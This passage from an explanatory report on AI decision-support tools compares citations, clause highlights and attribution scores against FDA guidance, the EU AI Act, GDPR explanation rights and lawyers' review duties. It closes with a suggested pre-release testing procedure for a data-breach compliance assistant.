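| Decision before the answer | The officer thinks about the exception before seeing a conclusion | Buçinca and colleagues found less over-reliance, but no gain in overall accuracy |
| Separate claims | The deadline has support and the duty doesn't | Mixed: Martin-Boyle and colleagues found less trust but no change in editing |
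| What was not searched | The officer can't otherwise see this gap | None; a precaution |
| No confidence score | Users interpret it in different ways, and it can mislead them | Warren and colleagues, on impressions only |

The line about what was not searched also replaces a general disclaimer. It changes with the question, so officers may be slower to ignore it, but this too is untested.

The prompt to decide first is the design choice most likely to annoy people, so the tool should show it only for questions that lead to a legal decision. An officer who only wants to look up the wording of Article 33 shouldn't have to answer a question first. An officer who answers "Not enough information" also needs a next step, because the 72 hours keep running while they find out about the encryption. The screen should show the deadline and whom to ask in the IT department.

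## Meeting legal and professional duties to explain and verify

None of the rules covered here requires a tool to cite sources, highlight clauses or score its prompt. Under American rules, physicians and lawyers are expected to check a tool's output, and EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions about them. A display that helps a professional check an output may be useless for explaining a decision to the person it affects.

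### The FDA's test for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device, but software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, must work from medical information, and must give recommendations to a health professional, not a patient. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

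FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the fourth condition in other ways. The guidance recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the inputs, and how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should identify missing patient data, and users should be able to identify the sources, for example from a guideline's date or version. A product following this guidance would show the sources' names, which were hidden in the trial of CORA, the dermatology assistant.

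In one of the guidance's examples, software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It fails the fourth condition because physicians can't open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. In another example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram but doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or show which variables most influenced the suggestion. Attribution scores might identify those variables, if they passed the tests described earlier.

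Software for urgent decisions fails the FDA's test regardless of what it displays, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA still hasn't clarified which decisions are "time critical".

The CORA trial showed that being able to review the basis doesn't guarantee a good review. According to the FDA guidance, some developers may need usability testing to check whether they meet the fourth condition.

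### Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that deployers, the organisations using them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14 on human oversight, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output.

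Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. A provider can warn users about over-reliance, for example, but the deployer decides how many cases each person must review in a day.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The laptop assistant probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III includes AI that helps courts research the law but not AI that helps a company's compliance staff do so.

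Providers still have little guidance on what makes an output interpretable. Only one of the official technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared when the European Parliament updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025), in October 2026, and that standard concerns quality management. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight experts. One said that tools like SHAP are too technical for most users, and others feared that companies would add superficial explanations just to comply.

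Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* requires the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The deployer therefore needs to record what its staff did with the system's output, because citations and scores don't include this information.

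The July amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can use the article's right to an explanation before then.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15(1)(h), the organisation responsible for the data must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

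The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

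This calls for something close to prompt attribution, but not a list of scores. In an invented example, a lender's model refuses a loan application in all 20 runs. When the lender changes only the monthly income, from €2,000 to €2,300, the model refuses it in one of 20 runs. Telling the applicant "With €300 more a month, you would almost certainly have got the loan" is more useful than giving them "income: 0.41". A fluent explanation written by the model might describe a procedure the lender never applied.

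Adding a human reviewer doesn't always remove the duty. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The laptop answer is different because it concerns the company's own duty and the officer makes the decision.

### Lawyers' duties

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. It interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct, which don't bind lawyers directly but influence state rules. As Williams describes it, lawyers must reasonably understand a tool's capabilities and limitations, though they may draw on others' expertise. How much of the tool's output they must check depends on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

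The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules, effective 1 June 2026. Part 161 allows lawyers and people representing themselves to use AI to prepare court papers, and its policy is that they shouldn't have to disclose this.

Under a model rule that each court may adopt, anyone who used AI to prepare a court paper must carefully review it and make sure it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. By signing the paper, they certify that they did so, and the court may sanction them if they didn't. Checking only that each case exists could satisfy the model rule's wording, because a real case that doesn't support the argument isn't invented. But anyone who signs a New York court paper already certifies that it contains no false material statement of fact or frivolous argument.

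The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* describes a bill that would require a sworn statement when AI helps draft a legal document, disclosing that use and confirming that a person verified the generated content.

### Which display helps with which duty

A person affected by a decision, unlike a professional checking an answer, needs to know what led to it, even if the decision was lawful. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that without this information people can't detect errors or discrimination, or challenge an unfair outcome.

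| Duty | Citation | Clause highlight | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA test | Useful, with the guideline's version | Useful if it includes exclusions | Could identify the inputs that mattered |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Helps staff check the output | Helps staff find the relevant words | Only if tested and in plain language |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Can show the rule, not the AI's role | Same limit | Of little use without a record of what staff did |
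| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Can show the rule, not the effect of personal data | Same limit | Useful as a tested "what if", not as a number |
| Opinion 512 and Part 161 | Useful if the lawyer opens the case | Helps check quotations | Doesn't help verify the law |

### Whether review duties work without evidence

Williams, who works in New York's appellate court, examined the rules, reports and training materials that guide the state's courts and lawyers. These materials tell lawyers to review AI output carefully. To decide where to focus their review, lawyers need to know how often a particular tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are, and how often reviewers catch them. Williams argues that there isn't adequate evidence on these questions, and that institutions rely instead on policies, training and sign-offs.

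In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed documents with invented content. Williams notes that the policy didn't specify how much checking the tool and task required. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI tools, but Williams says such courses have no body of evidence to teach from.

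Private testing is a weak substitute because a lawyer may test a tool on short documents and then use it on long ones, or the vendor may change the model without changing its name. Some of the guidance also tells legal aid organisations to measure error rates themselves, although they have few resources to do so.

Williams contrasts this with software that finds relevant documents for a lawsuit. Courts have accepted such software for more than a decade because researchers can measure how many relevant documents it misses by having people label a sample. A legal brief has no fixed set of right answers to sample from.

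There is still a good case for review duties. New York's advisory committee argued that they aren't new, because people who sign court papers already had to ensure their accuracy, according to Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*. Review duties also place responsibility on someone who knows the case and whom a court can sanction. Some checks can also be done without knowing a tool's error rate. For example, anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether a case exists, and Williams accepts that lawyers have adequate tools for this.

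Error rates matter most when a lawyer wants to check only part of a tool's output, or when checking the output can't reveal the problem, as when the tool omits a relevant authority. A duty to review is therefore a reasonable minimum, but a lawyer's signature is poor evidence that the tool is safe to use. The companies that build and buy these tools are better placed than individual users to collect evidence of safety before release.

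### An acceptance procedure

Suppose the company from the laptop example wants to release its assistant for questions about data breaches. It should first write down the task, model version, document collection and pass marks. No law sets these marks, so the ones below are suggestions:

| Test before release | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|
| Software checks that each source exists and each quotation matches | Any invented source or altered quotation |
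| Software checks dates and jurisdictions | Any draft, repealed or foreign rule presented as the law in force |
| Experts compare each claim with its source | Any unsupported claim that could make staff miss a duty |
| Experts compare each answer with a list of required provisions | Any missing exception or linked duty on a critical question |
| The assistant gets questions its documents can't settle | A definite answer to any critical one |
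| Developers test attribution scores by removing, repeating and planting clauses | None: remove the scores from the display and release without them |
| Staff answer questions at random with or without the display | A possible rise in accepted wrong answers or missed reports above the limit set in advance |

These limits are strict, and the assistants tested on EU regulation would probably have failed some of them. A company whose assistant fails can still release a narrower version that, for critical questions, shows the relevant passages and leaves the conclusion to the officer.

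If the assistant invents no sources in 300 independent test answers, it could still invent them in as many as 1 per cent of all answers (at 95 per cent confidence), because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. At 50 questions a day, a 1 per cent rate would mean one answer with an invented source every two days on average. The software should therefore keep checking sources and quotations in every answer after release.

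The staff trial should measure the reliance rates described earlier, and the display should not pass merely because the trial finds no statistically significant difference. Suppose each group judges 200 wrong answers and accepts 35 per cent of them. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is about nine percentage points either way, and wider in practice because each person judges several answers. A trial of this size can't rule out that the display raises the acceptance rate by five points, so a company that sets its limit there needs a larger trial.

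For each release, the company should keep the test questions, the results by task, the pass marks and the name of the person who approved it. For each answer used in a legal decision, it should keep:

- the full prompt, including the retrieved passages and their version dates
- the model version, the answer and the display that the officer saw
- the sources the officer opened
- the officer's decision and the reasons for it

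Williams notes that a court considering sanctions may need to reconstruct the prompt and tool version. Records of these can contain personal or privileged information, so the company should restrict access and set a deletion date.

The officer's reasons matter most for the lost laptop, because Article 33(5) of the GDPR requires the company's record of a breach to let the authority verify that the company followed the rules. If the officer decides not to report the loss because the disk was encrypted, the record should include the IT department's confirmation that the disk was encrypted, the key was safe and the data was backed up. A copy of the assistant's answer wouldn't prove any of these.

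The company should repeat the tests whenever the model, the documents or the law changes. If the 96-hour deadline becomes law, the company should switch off answers about breach reporting, update the tool's copies of the regulation and the company policy, and switch the answers back on only after they pass the tests.
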